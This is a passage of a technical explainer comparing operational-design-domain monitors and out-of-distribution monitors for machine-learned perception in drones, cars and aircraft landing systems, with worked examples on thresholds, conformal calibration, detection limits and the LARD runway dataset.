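Software cuts the remaining data into short windows and labels each one by whether a failure follows within a set number of steps. The windows have to be long enough to distinguish a small patch of skid marks, from which TaxiNet may recover, from a long stretch that could lead the aircraft off the runway. The monitor also has to predict failures early enough for the fallback to take over. If a pilot needs five seconds to do so and readings arrive twice a second, it has to predict at least ten steps ahead. A classifier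 trained on the labelled windows then serves as the monitor.

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) refines such monitors with counterexamples, which are cases the monitor got wrong. The method needs only the learned component's behaviour in simulation, not access to its internals. The paper evaluates the method on automated driving.

In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) restates the formal definition behind this work. A sequence of observations is inside the ODD only if every run that could have produced it continues to meet the safety requirement for a given number of further steps. Hidden conditions therefore shrink the ODD. If the aircraft has no sensor for skid marks, the same weather and time of day can precede both a safe run and a failure,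 so under the strict definition they would be outside the ODD. In practice, the training data contain contradictory labels for identical observations, and engineers have to decide how to resolve them.

Cluitmans tested a variation of the approach on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting a parked one. The monitors were decision trees, which classify a case by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the car braked whenever a monitor raised an alarm. In simple scenarios, collisions became very rare and the alarm rate stayed stable. In more complex ones, the trees overfitted, learning accidental details of the training runs, and raised far more alarms than the number of collisions justified.

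Counting collisions alone would have hidden this weakness. A monitor that always raises an alarm prevents every collision, but it also stops the car from making any progress. Counting only correct predictions would also mislead, because a car can brake after a correct alarm and still crash. Cluitmans therefore measured collisions, alarms and late alarms separately. Torfah's group has also combined several decision trees, for example by voting, to reduce the effect of one tree's mistakes.

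### Seen before or found safe

For the kernel method, "inside the ODD" means close to the recorded conditions, while for a monitor trained on simulated failures, it means that similar simulated runs met the safety requirement. The two methods can therefore give different answers for the drone's person detector, even when the simulator is accurate and each method works as intended.

| Condition | Boundary around records | Monitor trained on simulated failures |
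|---|---|---|
| Often flown, detector works | Inside | Inside |
| Often flown, detector misses people | Inside | Outside |
| Never flown, detector works in simulation | Outside | Inside |
| Neither flown nor simulated | Outside | Depends on the classifier |

The second row describes the more dangerous weakness of drawing the boundary around recorded data. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned ODD includes any unsafe conditions in the data, and that engineers have to establish safety separately. Someone has to examine the records and mark the unsafe ones, which is difficult if nobody noticed at the time that the detector had missed a person.

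The last row shows a weakness of learning from simulation. The TaxiNet simulations stop at 6 pm. If a decision tree tests only whether the time is later than 5 pm, it will treat 10 pm the same as 5.30 pm. Such a monitor needs outer limits on its own inputs, which a boundary around the simulated conditions could supply. Its labels also depend on the simulator. If real rain on a lens looks different from simulated rain, the monitor may accept weather in which the network fails.

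Engineers could combine the two approaches by using simulated failures in the kernel method as points known to lie outside the domain. The boundary would then reflect both experience and failures, but the guarantee would still cover only the failures the simulations produced.

### Is a learned boundary just an OOD detector?

A monitor that compares current conditions with past data seems much like an OOD monitor, and the mathematics supports this view. Christensen and colleagues call the permitted records "in-distribution" and the excluded ones "out-of-distribution", and they relate their formula to established methods for estimating where data lie. One such method, a Gaussian mixture model, ranked the test points slightly better than their formula did on all five artificial regions in the comparison.

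The researchers argue for the method on other grounds. It works on named physical parameters, so an engineer can see that an alarm came from, say, an unfamiliar combination of altitude and speed. With an OOD monitor that compares images by a neural network's internal values, the engineer can't read the cause directly. The kernel method uses no neural network, and it is deterministic, so the same inputs and settings always produce the same boundary. When the researchers shuffled the records, the affinities changed by no more than rounding error.

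The choice of parameters is a stronger part of this reply than determinism, because some older statistical methods are also deterministic and engineers could apply them to altitude and speed just as well. The learned boundary is best understood as an OOD detector for operating conditions. It can miss problems that an OOD monitor for images might catch. For example, it would not react to tape over the lens, and neither would the drone's hand-written limits.

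Whether a learned boundary also serves as an ODD depends on what engineers do with it. They can review it, remove unsafe conditions, add permitted conditions missing from the records, and then fix the result as a specification. If software instead redraws the boundary after every batch of flights, records of a drone repeatedly straying beyond its limits could widen those limits. Christensen and colleagues leave controlled updates to a learned ODD for future work.

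## How does an out-of-distribution monitor judge an input?

An OOD monitor turns each input into a single number, the score, which should be higher the less the input resembles the training data. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor rejects the input:

reject x if s(x) > t

Here x is the input, s is the score and t is the threshold. Engineers usually choose t by scoring images that they count as in distribution and finding a value that only a few of the scores exceed. With 10,000 images and a target of 1%, 100 of the scores should exceed t. Images held back from training are better for this, because a score fitted to the training images is often lower for those images than for new ones of the same kind.

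This procedure requires no OOD images, which helps because nobody can collect every kind of strange image in advance. But it sets only how often the monitor rejects ordinary images, and how many strange ones the monitor catches depends on the score. Torens and colleagues describe the cutoff as a trade-off. Filtering out more images should improve the person detector's results on the rest, but it also leaves the drone without a usable detector more often.

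### Measuring the whole image

The DLR team interviewed experts on machine perception to choose its four image measures: brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. Each runs from 0 to 1.

To measure brightness, the monitor converts the image to greyscale, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and divides the average value by 255. Saturation is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255. Hazy weather can lower saturation.

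Entropy depends on how evenly the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels. If p(i) is the share of pixels at level i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and an image that uses all 256 grey levels equally has an entropy of 8, so the monitor divides by 8 to scale the value to between 0 and 1. The monitor uses entropy as a proxy for contrast because the pixels in a low-contrast image fall into few grey levels. The proxy is imperfect, since a chessboard of pure black and white has extreme contrast but an entropy of 1, or 0.125 after the division.

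For edges, a filter compares each pixel with its neighbours and gives high values where they differ sharply. The measure is the share of pixels whose filtered value is at least 25.

On the flight with tape over the lens, only the edge measure changed clearly. Its highest value with tape was 0.01 and its lowest value on the comparison flights was 0.1, so any limit between them would have separated the taped images from the others. Three layers of tape blur the image heavily, though, and a lightly smeared lens would be harder to tell from a clean one.

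The DLR design has fixed limits for plainly unusable images, such as very dark ones, and further limits based on the training data. To set the second kind, the team computes each measure for every training image and fits a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose height at x is proportional to

x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b set the curve's position and width. For example, if both are 20, the curve is a symmetrical hump around 0.5, with 1% of its area below about 0.32 and 1% above about 0.68. The monitor can use these two points, called quantiles, as limits. The limits are reliable only if the curve fits the training data well. Training images from sunny and overcast days might form two humps, which a single-humped curve cannot fit.

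Using several limits at once raises the number of rejections. Suppose each of the four measures rejects 1% of in-distribution images, and the monitor rejects an image if any measure is outside its limits. If the measures are independent, the total is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039

or nearly 4%. If the same images are extreme on all four measures, the total is only 1%.

A limit that excludes 1% of the training images can exclude far more of the images that a system receives in operation. Dario and colleagues rebuilt this monitor for a system that finds runways in camera images during landing, and gave 1% as an example of the quantile. It rejected about 19% of 2,212 test images with no added corruption. If the test images had followed the fitted curves, cutting off 1% at both ends of all four measures would have rejected at most 8% of them. They probably did not follow the curves, because they showed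 79 runways, none of them among the 22 in the training set, and some were taken from positions outside the ODD. The training data excluded images from such positions.

Whole-image measures also change very little when a small object appears. The DLR detector works on images of 1280 by 960 pixels. An unfamiliar object of 40 by 40 pixels covers 0.13% of that area, so it can change the average brightness by at most 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dario and colleagues conclude that detecting semantic shift requires methods complex enough to interpret what an image contains.

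### Finding unusual combinations

An image can be normal on every measure and still combine the values in a way that no training image does. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues use to assess their four measures together, takes this into account. If x is the list of measurements for an image, μ the average list over the training images and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together, the distance is

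d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Take two measures, say entropy and edges, and rescale each so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Suppose that their correlation is 0.9, meaning that images with high entropy nearly always have many edges too. For an image with values z₁ and z₂, the formula becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2 × 0.9 × z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − 0.9²)

| Image | z₁ | z₂ | d² | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
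| High entropy, many edges | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.45 / 0.19 = 2.4 | 1.5 |
| High entropy, few edges | 1.5 | −1.5 | 8.55 / 0.19 = 45 | 6.7 |

Neither value is unusual by itself, since 13% of training images are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average on any one measure if the measures follow a bell curve. But the two measures rise and fall together, so they rarely differ by much. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, and in the second image they differ by 3, or 6.7 standard deviations. With two bell-shaped measures, a cutoff of about 3.0 rejects 1% of training images. It would accept the first image and reject the second, while separate 1% limits on each measure would accept both.

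Distance from the training data's average works best when the data form a single cluster around it. If half the training images come from noon and half from dusk, the average lies between the two groups. An image of medium brightness is close to that average and gets a low score, although no training image looks like it.

### Comparing an image with individual training examples

Nearest-neighbour methods measure how far an image is from the closest training images rather than from the average. In the example above, the image of medium brightness would be far from both groups and get a high score.

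Monitors usually compare images by their features, the values (perhaps a few hundred per image) that a neural network computes in one of its layers. Comparing pixels works badly because a small camera movement changes most of them even when the scene stays the same. The score is the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training image, where engineers choose k. Setting k above 1 prevents a single mislabelled or corrupted training image from giving nearby inputs a low score.

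The monitor's judgement depends on what information the features preserve. A network trained to find people may discard information that does not help with that task, so two very different scenes can have similar features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this objection to all scores based on a classifier's features or uncertainty. Training teaches a classifier to tell its own classes apart, which is a different task from recognising that an image belongs to none of them.

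### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Engineers train it on the same images as the model it protects, adjusting it until the rebuilt images match the originals as closely as possible. If xᵢ is the value of pixel i, x̂ᵢ its rebuilt value and m the number of pixels, the score is the reconstruction error:

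s(x) = (1/m) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The code is too short to store an arbitrary picture, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as grey concrete and straight painted lines. It should reconstruct an image without those regularities poorly, which gives a high error. However, some unfamiliar images are easy to reconstruct. A nearly white frame from a camera in thick fog contains so little detail that the network may reproduce it well even from a poor code.

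A monitor can also examine the code instead of the rebuilt image, for example by computing the Mahalanobis distance between a new code and the training codes. An image with a small reconstruction error may still have an unusual code.

### Using the model's own confidence

The cheapest scores use numbers that the protected model computes anyway. The function that turns a classifier's raw scores, or logits, into percentages is called softmax. For class i with logit zᵢ, the percentage is

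pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A monitor can reject an image if the classifier's highest softmax probability is too low. Dario and colleagues describe this as the pioneering baseline for the field. Its weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier gives a clear photograph of a cat logits of 10 for cat and 7 for dog, and gives a photograph of a frog logits of 3 and 0. The difference is 3 in both cases, so softmax assigns both images a 95% probability of being a cat.

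The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits:

E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

The cat gets an energy of −10.05 and the frog −3.05. The monitor treats inputs with higher energy as less familiar, so with a threshold of −5 it would accept the cat and reject the frog. This works only if unfamiliar images produce smaller logits, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that they will.

Softmax and energy scores are standard OOD methods in the machine-learning literature, but Dario and colleagues classify them as OMS monitors, along with distances computed on the protected model's own features. They do so because engineers cannot tell from such a score's alarm whether the image was unusual or the model misread an ordinary one. Under their definition, an OOD monitor may use only the input and other sensor data, as the DLR measures do.

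Most of these scores were also designed for classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. A person detector attaches a confidence to each box it draws, so when it detects no one, the monitor has no confidence to check. Dario and colleagues found very few OOD methods designed for object detection.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An edge value of 0.08 or an energy of −3 does not show how rare such a value is. Engineers usually choose alarm thresholds by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which reviews ways to calibrate them. The main one is conformal calibration, which Christensen and colleagues also used to set thresholds for learned ODD boundaries. It works with any score and converts it into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of held-back in-distribution images. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach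 (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration images. The monitor rejects an image if p is no higher than a chosen level, such as 0.01.

When n = 999, the monitor rejects a new image if nine or fewer calibration scores are at least as large as the image's score. If four are, p is 5/1000, or 0.005, and the monitor rejects the image. If 30 are, p is 0.031 and the image passes.

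*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short proof that this limits rejections to 1%. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 calibration scores, so its chance of being in the top ten is 10/1000. The proof does not depend on how the score works or how the images are distributed.

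The monitor needs at least 99 calibration images to reject inputs at the 1% level. With only 50, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so it would never reject anything.

The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. Under that assumption, the method bounds the false-alarm rate, which is the share of in-distribution images that the monitor rejects. A rejected in-distribution image counts as a false alarm even if the model would have failed on it.

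The guarantee does not cover detection. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, the guarantee would still hold and the monitor would reject 1% of ordinary images, but it would also reject only 1% of images taken through a cracked lens. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that the quality of the score does not affect the guarantee but determines how many anomalies the monitor finds.

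Exchangeability is hard to achieve on a moving vehicle because successive video frames resemble one another, and light and weather drift over hours and months. A thousand frames from one flight therefore contain much less information about the next flight than a thousand frames from different days. Dario and colleagues had a similar problem when they split their data for training and validation. They kept all images of the same runway together so that the validation images would not be too similar to the training images. Engineers can likewise calibrate the monitor on flights or sites that were not used in training.

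Statisticians have also relaxed the assumption. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites a proof by Oliveira and colleagues that the method still works for many kinds of dependent data, though with a weaker guarantee. No such extension helps if the operating data differ from the calibration data in a way nobody has modelled.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the 1% rejection rate is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, whereas a real monitor uses just one. With 999 calibration images, about one set in twenty would give the monitor a true rejection rate of roughly 1.6% or more for as long as it used that set. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but using them can reduce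 the number of outliers the monitor detects.

A 1% limit per image also allows many rejections over a whole flight. The DLR detector processes up to 15 frames a second, and at that rate the monitor would reject a frame about every seven seconds on average even when nothing is wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on robots with learned controllers, instead limits the chance of any false alarm during a successful run, so the calibration examples are complete runs rather than single images. A 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration runs, and the guarantee again holds only if conditions do not change.

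Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it rejects only 1% of in-distribution images. Suppose one image in 1,000 is out of distribution and the monitor catches 90% of those. Among 100,000 images, it correctly rejects 90 of the 100 out-of-distribution images but also rejects 999 in-distribution ones, so about 92% of its rejections are false alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend controlling this proportion, the false discovery rate, when people have to investigate each alarm. Methods for controlling it are more conservative on a live stream than on a finished batch, because the monitor has to accept or reject each image before later ones arrive.

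### Why no score detects every change

A better score can catch more kinds of change, but no score catches all of them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* for monitors that judge one input at a time, even when the training distribution is known exactly. A score reduces an image to one number, so many different images share a score. A new distribution can make some of these images more common and others rarer without changing how often each score occurs. The monitor then rejects the new images exactly as often as the old ones, which is no better than guessing.

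Turning an image upside down, for example, does not change any of the four DLR measures (brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges). If a mechanic installed a landing camera the wrong way up, a monitor based on these measures would give each upside-down runway image the same score as its upright version. Adding a measure that depends on orientation would let the monitor detect this error, but it would still miss other changes.

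*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether more training data would help. It calls OOD detection learnable for a given class of possible in-distribution and OOD data if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best achievable error rate as the in-distribution training data grow, whichever possibility in the class is true. The paper proves that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm can do this if the class includes every possibility.

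Judging an input is difficult when the training distribution overlaps with a new one. A misty image, for example, could belong to either. It is better to accept the image if new conditions are rare and to reject it if they are common. Collecting more training data does not help, because the training data contain no information about how common new conditions are.

Fang and colleagues also prove that OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when no image could belong to both distributions, under certain conditions on the set of decision rules available to the algorithm. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they obtain similar results for a measure of success that does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. They recommend designing different algorithms for different situations rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

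These theorems describe the worst case, and they leave room for success under narrower assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection becomes learnable if all OOD inputs lie more than some known distance τ from all in-distribution inputs. Their general procedure rejects every input that could be out of distribution, given the training examples and the assumptions. In this case, it amounts to a nearest-neighbour rule:

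accept x if its distance to the closest training example is at most τ

This rule never accepts an OOD input, because any input close enough to a training example to be accepted must be in distribution. It may reject many in-distribution inputs at first, but it rejects fewer as more training data fill the gaps between examples. The amount of data it needs depends on the distribution, so engineers cannot calculate it in advance unless they can put an upper limit on how far apart in-distribution inputs may be.

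Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. The assumption is plausible when a cat-or-dog classifier is shown a frog, but much less plausible for fog. Fog thickens gradually from conditions the training data covers well to conditions in which a camera is useless, so there is no gap in which to set a threshold.

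### When unfamiliar images look more probable

The most direct approach would be to estimate the training distribution itself and reject improbable images. Generative models, which can produce new images like those in their training data, seem well suited to this, because some of them can also compute a likelihood for any given image. (For images, this is strictly a probability density, but a higher value should still mean a more ordinary image.)

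Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs than to inputs like its training data. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs. They report the results in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value of each pixel, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

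| Training data | Held-back images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

A monitor that rejected images with low likelihoods would therefore have been more likely to accept the house numbers than the kind of image the model was trained on. Two other types of generative model had the same problem. But a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles higher likelihoods.

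Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained the result, for a simplified version of Glow, by how much the images vary. Suppose each image is described only by its brightness. The training images' brightness follows a wide bell curve centred on 0.5, and every new image has a brightness of almost exactly 0.5. The new images have a higher average likelihood than the training images because they all sit under the peak of the curve, while many training images lie further out.

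A follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), proposes that a monitor should also flag images that are too probable. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is not typical, because nearly every real sequence has about 600 heads. A test based on this idea detected many of the difficult cases, but its results for the same pair of data sets varied drastically from one generative model to another.

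Zhang and colleagues reject the explanation that house numbers are probable but untypical examples of animal and vehicle photographs. If they were, someone who collected such photographs for long enough would eventually get a house number. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible and conclude that the models estimate the distribution badly, assigning high likelihoods where the true value should be zero. Their account fits the variation between models better, since a property of the data alone should not depend so much on which model is used to estimate it. It also suggests improving the models instead of adding an upper limit. Under either account, a high likelihood from such a model gives a monitor in use today only weak evidence that an image is familiar.

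### How researchers compare OOD monitors

Benchmarks usually mix held-back in-distribution images with images from another data set and test how well a score separates them. The most common measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen OOD image as less familiar than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

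A monitor with a high AUC can still miss every OOD input at the threshold used in operation. Suppose every OOD image scores higher than 90% of in-distribution images but lower than the other 10%. The AUC is 0.9, but a threshold that rejects only 1% of in-distribution images catches none of the OOD ones. Another score with the same AUC might catch 80% of them at that rejection rate. For a vehicle, the detection rate at the planned threshold is more informative than the AUC.

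Some tests on video and other sequences use "point adjustment", which counts a whole abnormal stretch as detected if the monitor flags any moment in it. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites two analyses showing that this inflates the scores of detectors that are close to random. A monitor that rejects 1% of frames at random has an 87% chance of rejecting at least one of 200 foggy frames, and would then get credit for detecting all 200.

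Results also depend heavily on the choice of data sets. In an early benchmark, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018), existing methods quickly approached random guessing as the images became larger and more realistic. In 2025, Garov and Chaudhuri described the performance of OOD methods on a number of benchmarks as reasonable, but noted that many popular benchmarks clearly separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution data. Shared toolkits such as OpenOOD now make it easier to run many methods under the same conditions. However, a method's rank on photographs of everyday objects still gives little indication of how it would rank on images of a runway in fog, where the change is gradual and the task is detection rather than classification.

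Dario and colleagues' 2026 runway experiment is closer to that setting. They applied five standard corruptions at three strengths to all 2,212 test images and ran the monitor with the four DLR measures. The table gives the share of images the monitor rejected, including any the runway detector could have handled.

| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (random speckle) | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
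| Brightness | 81% | 98% | 100% |
| Fog | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| Defocus blur | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Frosted blur | 20% | 19% | 72% |

The baseline for these figures is 19%, the share of uncorrupted inputs that the monitor rejected. With only four simple measures, the monitor recognised even slight noise almost every time. But small and medium frosted blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, hardly raised the rejection rate, a difference that an average over the five corruptions would have hidden. This is presumably because the blur distorts shapes but leaves the overall brightness, colour and amount of edges within their usual ranges.

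## How do the two monitors differ in practice, and can one replace the other?

Neither monitor can generally replace the other, because one can raise an alarm when the other, working correctly, does not. The ODD monitor compares current conditions with specified limits, while the OOD monitor compares the input with the model's training data. Developers try to make the two agree by collecting training data that match the ODD, but in one public set of runway images, more than a third of the training images lay outside the ODD.

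### Four combinations of conditions and familiarity

An input can be inside or outside the ODD, and it can be familiar (similar to the training data) or unfamiliar.

| Example | Inside the ODD? | Familiar? | Which monitor should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common speed-limit sign, seen on a European road by a car built for Europe | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| A rare European sign with few training images, seen by the same car | Yes | No | OOD monitor |
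| A runway seen from an aircraft banked at 12°, when the limit is 10° but the training images include such angles | No | Yes | ODD monitor |
| A Chinese sign, seen by the European car in China | No | No | Both |

The rare sign and the Chinese sign are examples from Hodge and colleagues, who describe a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The rare sign is inside the car's ODD because the car is supposed to handle European roads, but the detector may not have learned the sign from the few training pictures of it.

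Whether an OOD monitor would react to the rare sign depends on its design. Suppose only three training images show the sign, and the monitor measures the distance to the k-th closest training image. If k is 1, the closest image probably shows the same sign, so the score is low and the monitor accepts the input. If k is 10, the tenth-closest image has to show something else, so the score is probably higher. A monitor based on whole-image measures such as brightness would hardly react.

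The ODD monitor does not read signs, so it catches the Chinese sign indirectly, by comparing the car's satellite position with a map of the permitted region. If a lorry carried the same sign through Germany, the position check would pass and only the OOD monitor could react. Hodge and colleagues also mention the more ordinary case of a car designed for American roads and imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ.

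A car can also leave its ODD without encountering anything unfamiliar. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers a system whose operating domain is limited to Munich. A standard OOD monitor is unlikely to distinguish pictures of Munich from those of other German cities, so it would probably accept images from Augsburg. A position check would detect the exit immediately. The limit may exist for reasons that no camera can detect, such as a permit or a detailed map that covers only one city.

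*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains the difference in terms of two distributions. People describe the ODD through conditions such as weather, road features and traffic, while a sensor produces data whose distribution depends on those conditions but is not the same thing. One way to write this is

p(x) = Σ p(x | w) p(w)

where w is a set of conditions, p(w) is how often those conditions occur, and p(x | w) is how likely the camera is to record image x under them. The tape on the drone's lens changed p(x | w) but not the height, speed or position, so the ODD monitor had nothing to react to. Driving from Munich to Augsburg changes w, but p(x | w) is much the same in both cities, so an OOD monitor that receives only images has little to react to.

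### Training data from outside the ODD

Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution as a region inside the ODD because designers usually specify the ODD first and then collect or generate data to represent it. They acknowledge that, in theory, neither has to contain the other. If the training distribution did lie entirely inside the ODD, every input outside the ODD would also be out of distribution, and a perfect OOD monitor would make the ODD monitor unnecessary.

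The dataset in their own experiment, LARD, did not fit this drawing. It is a public collection of mostly synthetic images of runways as seen from a landing aircraft. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) defines a normal landing approach by six limits. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side of the centreline. Its nose may point up to 10 degrees left or right of the runway's direction and up to 8 degrees below the horizon, and it may bank by up to 10 degrees.

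Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images against these limits, and only 7,868 (64%) met all six. They used the limits to represent the whole ODD, although the written ODD also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings.

The way the images were made is a likely reason for the mismatch. Ducoffe and colleagues generated approaches by starting from the middle of each range and adding random noise that follows a bell curve, which has tails on both sides. Even if few values exceed any one limit, the excesses add up. If the six quantities were independent and each stayed within its range in 93% of the images, the share of images that met all six limits would be

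0.93⁶ = 0.65

An earlier check of LARD looked at a different property, whether the data cover the whole ODD. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, showed that the aircraft positions in the training images span the whole permitted approach. This is evidence of coverage, but data that cover the whole ODD can also extend beyond it. The paper lists a check that would reveal this, which is to trace in both directions between the ODD and the dataset. An aviation standard then in preparation calls for this tracing, partly to eliminate undesirable data.

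Cappi and colleagues also narrowed the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, the tool that produced their images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added a flight simulator that could produce other conditions, which made the restriction unnecessary. Narrowing an ODD to match the available data is prudent, but the limits then partly reflect what the image generator can produce rather than what the landing task involves.

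An OOD monitor fitted to all 12,212 images would have been a poor guide to the ODD, because 4,344 of them were outside it. Suppose engineers had set the monitor's threshold to reject 1% of the images, or 122. Even if every rejected image had been outside the ODD, the monitor would still have accepted 4,222 of the 4,344, or 97%.

Dario and colleagues removed those 4,344 images before training, so the remaining data met the six limits. But this does not make the monitor sensitive to the limits, because a runway photographed at a bank angle of 11 degrees can have the same brightness, colour and number of edges as one photographed at 9 degrees.

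Engineers can also keep such images and label them. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) present a second version of the dataset with an "Extended ODD" category for runways seen from just beyond the limits, where at least one quantity is outside its normal range but none exceeds twice the permitted limit. They trained one detector to find only runways inside the ODD and another to find runways in both categories. Of the 8,178 Extended ODD runways in the test images, the first detector still found 4,632 (57%), and the second found 7,808 (95%).

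On runways inside the strict ODD, the second detector had an average precision of 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the first. Average precision combines how many of the runways a detector finds with how well it avoids false detections. Much of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted the Extended ODD runways that the second detector found as false detections. With a score that tolerates such detections, the second detector reached 0.70 and the first 0.69.

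The detector may therefore still handle an image well when the aircraft is just beyond an ODD limit and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm correctly warns that the aircraft has left the conditions that designers specified for the detector, but it is a false alarm if it is used to reject an image that the detector got right.

*LARD 2.0* also includes airports with several runways, where the same image can show one runway inside the ODD and another outside it, because the limits apply to the aircraft's position relative to each runway. An OOD monitor that gives the whole image one score cannot distinguish between the two runways, but an ODD monitor can apply the limits to the intended runway if the navigation system identifies it.

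### The monitors side by side

The table compares typical designs, with an OOD monitor that checks camera images.

| | ODD monitor | OOD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the boundary | Limits specified by designers | Training data and a chosen threshold |
| Data needed | Requirements and tests that support the limits | Training images, plus held-back images for setting the threshold |
| Sensors | Often extra ones, such as satellite positioning and motion sensors | Usually the camera that already supplies the model |
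| Ease of verification | High for simple rules on measured quantities, low if a learned model has to recognise a condition | Engineers can check the calculation, but not list every change it will detect |
| What an operator learns from an alarm | Which limit the vehicle has crossed | That the image is unusual, often without the reason |
| Typical miss | A dirty lens or another change that no rule covers | Familiar-looking scenes outside the permitted conditions |
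| Typical false alarm | Operation just beyond a cautious limit, where the model still works | A slightly brighter image that the model handles correctly |
| What changes when engineers retrain the model | Nothing, unless designers also revise the ODD | New training data require refitting, and so do new internal features if the monitor uses them |

Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify rule-based ODD monitors. That advantage shrinks if the rules rely on a learned model, such as those Ünal and colleagues tested, to recognise fog or road markings. Cheng and colleagues observe that many OOD monitors are also learned, and argue that a component that checks another needs even more engineering rigour. How easy a monitor is to verify depends more on how it obtains its measurements than on whether it checks the ODD or the distribution.

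The order of the checks affects what an operator learns. In the runway experiment, each image goes through the ODD monitor first and reaches the OOD monitor only if it passes. Reversing the order would not change which images reach the detector, since an image has to pass both checks. But if an aircraft is outside its limits and its lens is dirty, the operator first learns about the limits. The OOD alarm comes only after the aircraft returns to its ODD. On the German Aerospace Center's drone, Torens and colleagues run the monitors side by side, so the operator can see both problems at once.

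The two boundaries also change for different reasons. The first version of LARD limits bank to 10 degrees throughout the approach. The second version allows 30 degrees between 6 and 4.5 kilometres from the runway, 15 degrees between 4.5 and 2.5 kilometres, and 10 degrees after that. An aircraft banked at 20 degrees five kilometres out is therefore outside the first version's ODD but inside the second's, whether or not anyone has retrained a model. Adding Extended ODD runways to a detector's training data makes them in-distribution but doesn't change any ODD limit.

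Guérin and colleagues define what counts as in distribution by the training data, so replacing a network with a different one trained on the same images does not change the in-distribution domain. After such a replacement, a monitor based on image brightness could stay as it is, but one that compares the network's internal values would need refitting, because the new network computes different values.

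### Competing meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers disagree about which of these checks to call OOD detection. Hodge and colleagues use the term for both. They call the Chinese sign OOD with respect to the ODD, and the rare European sign OOD with respect to the model but still inside the ODD. This broad usage suits their review, which covers methods from data collection to operation and includes related work on anomalies and novelty. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* also uses "OOD detection" for finding inputs outside an ODD.

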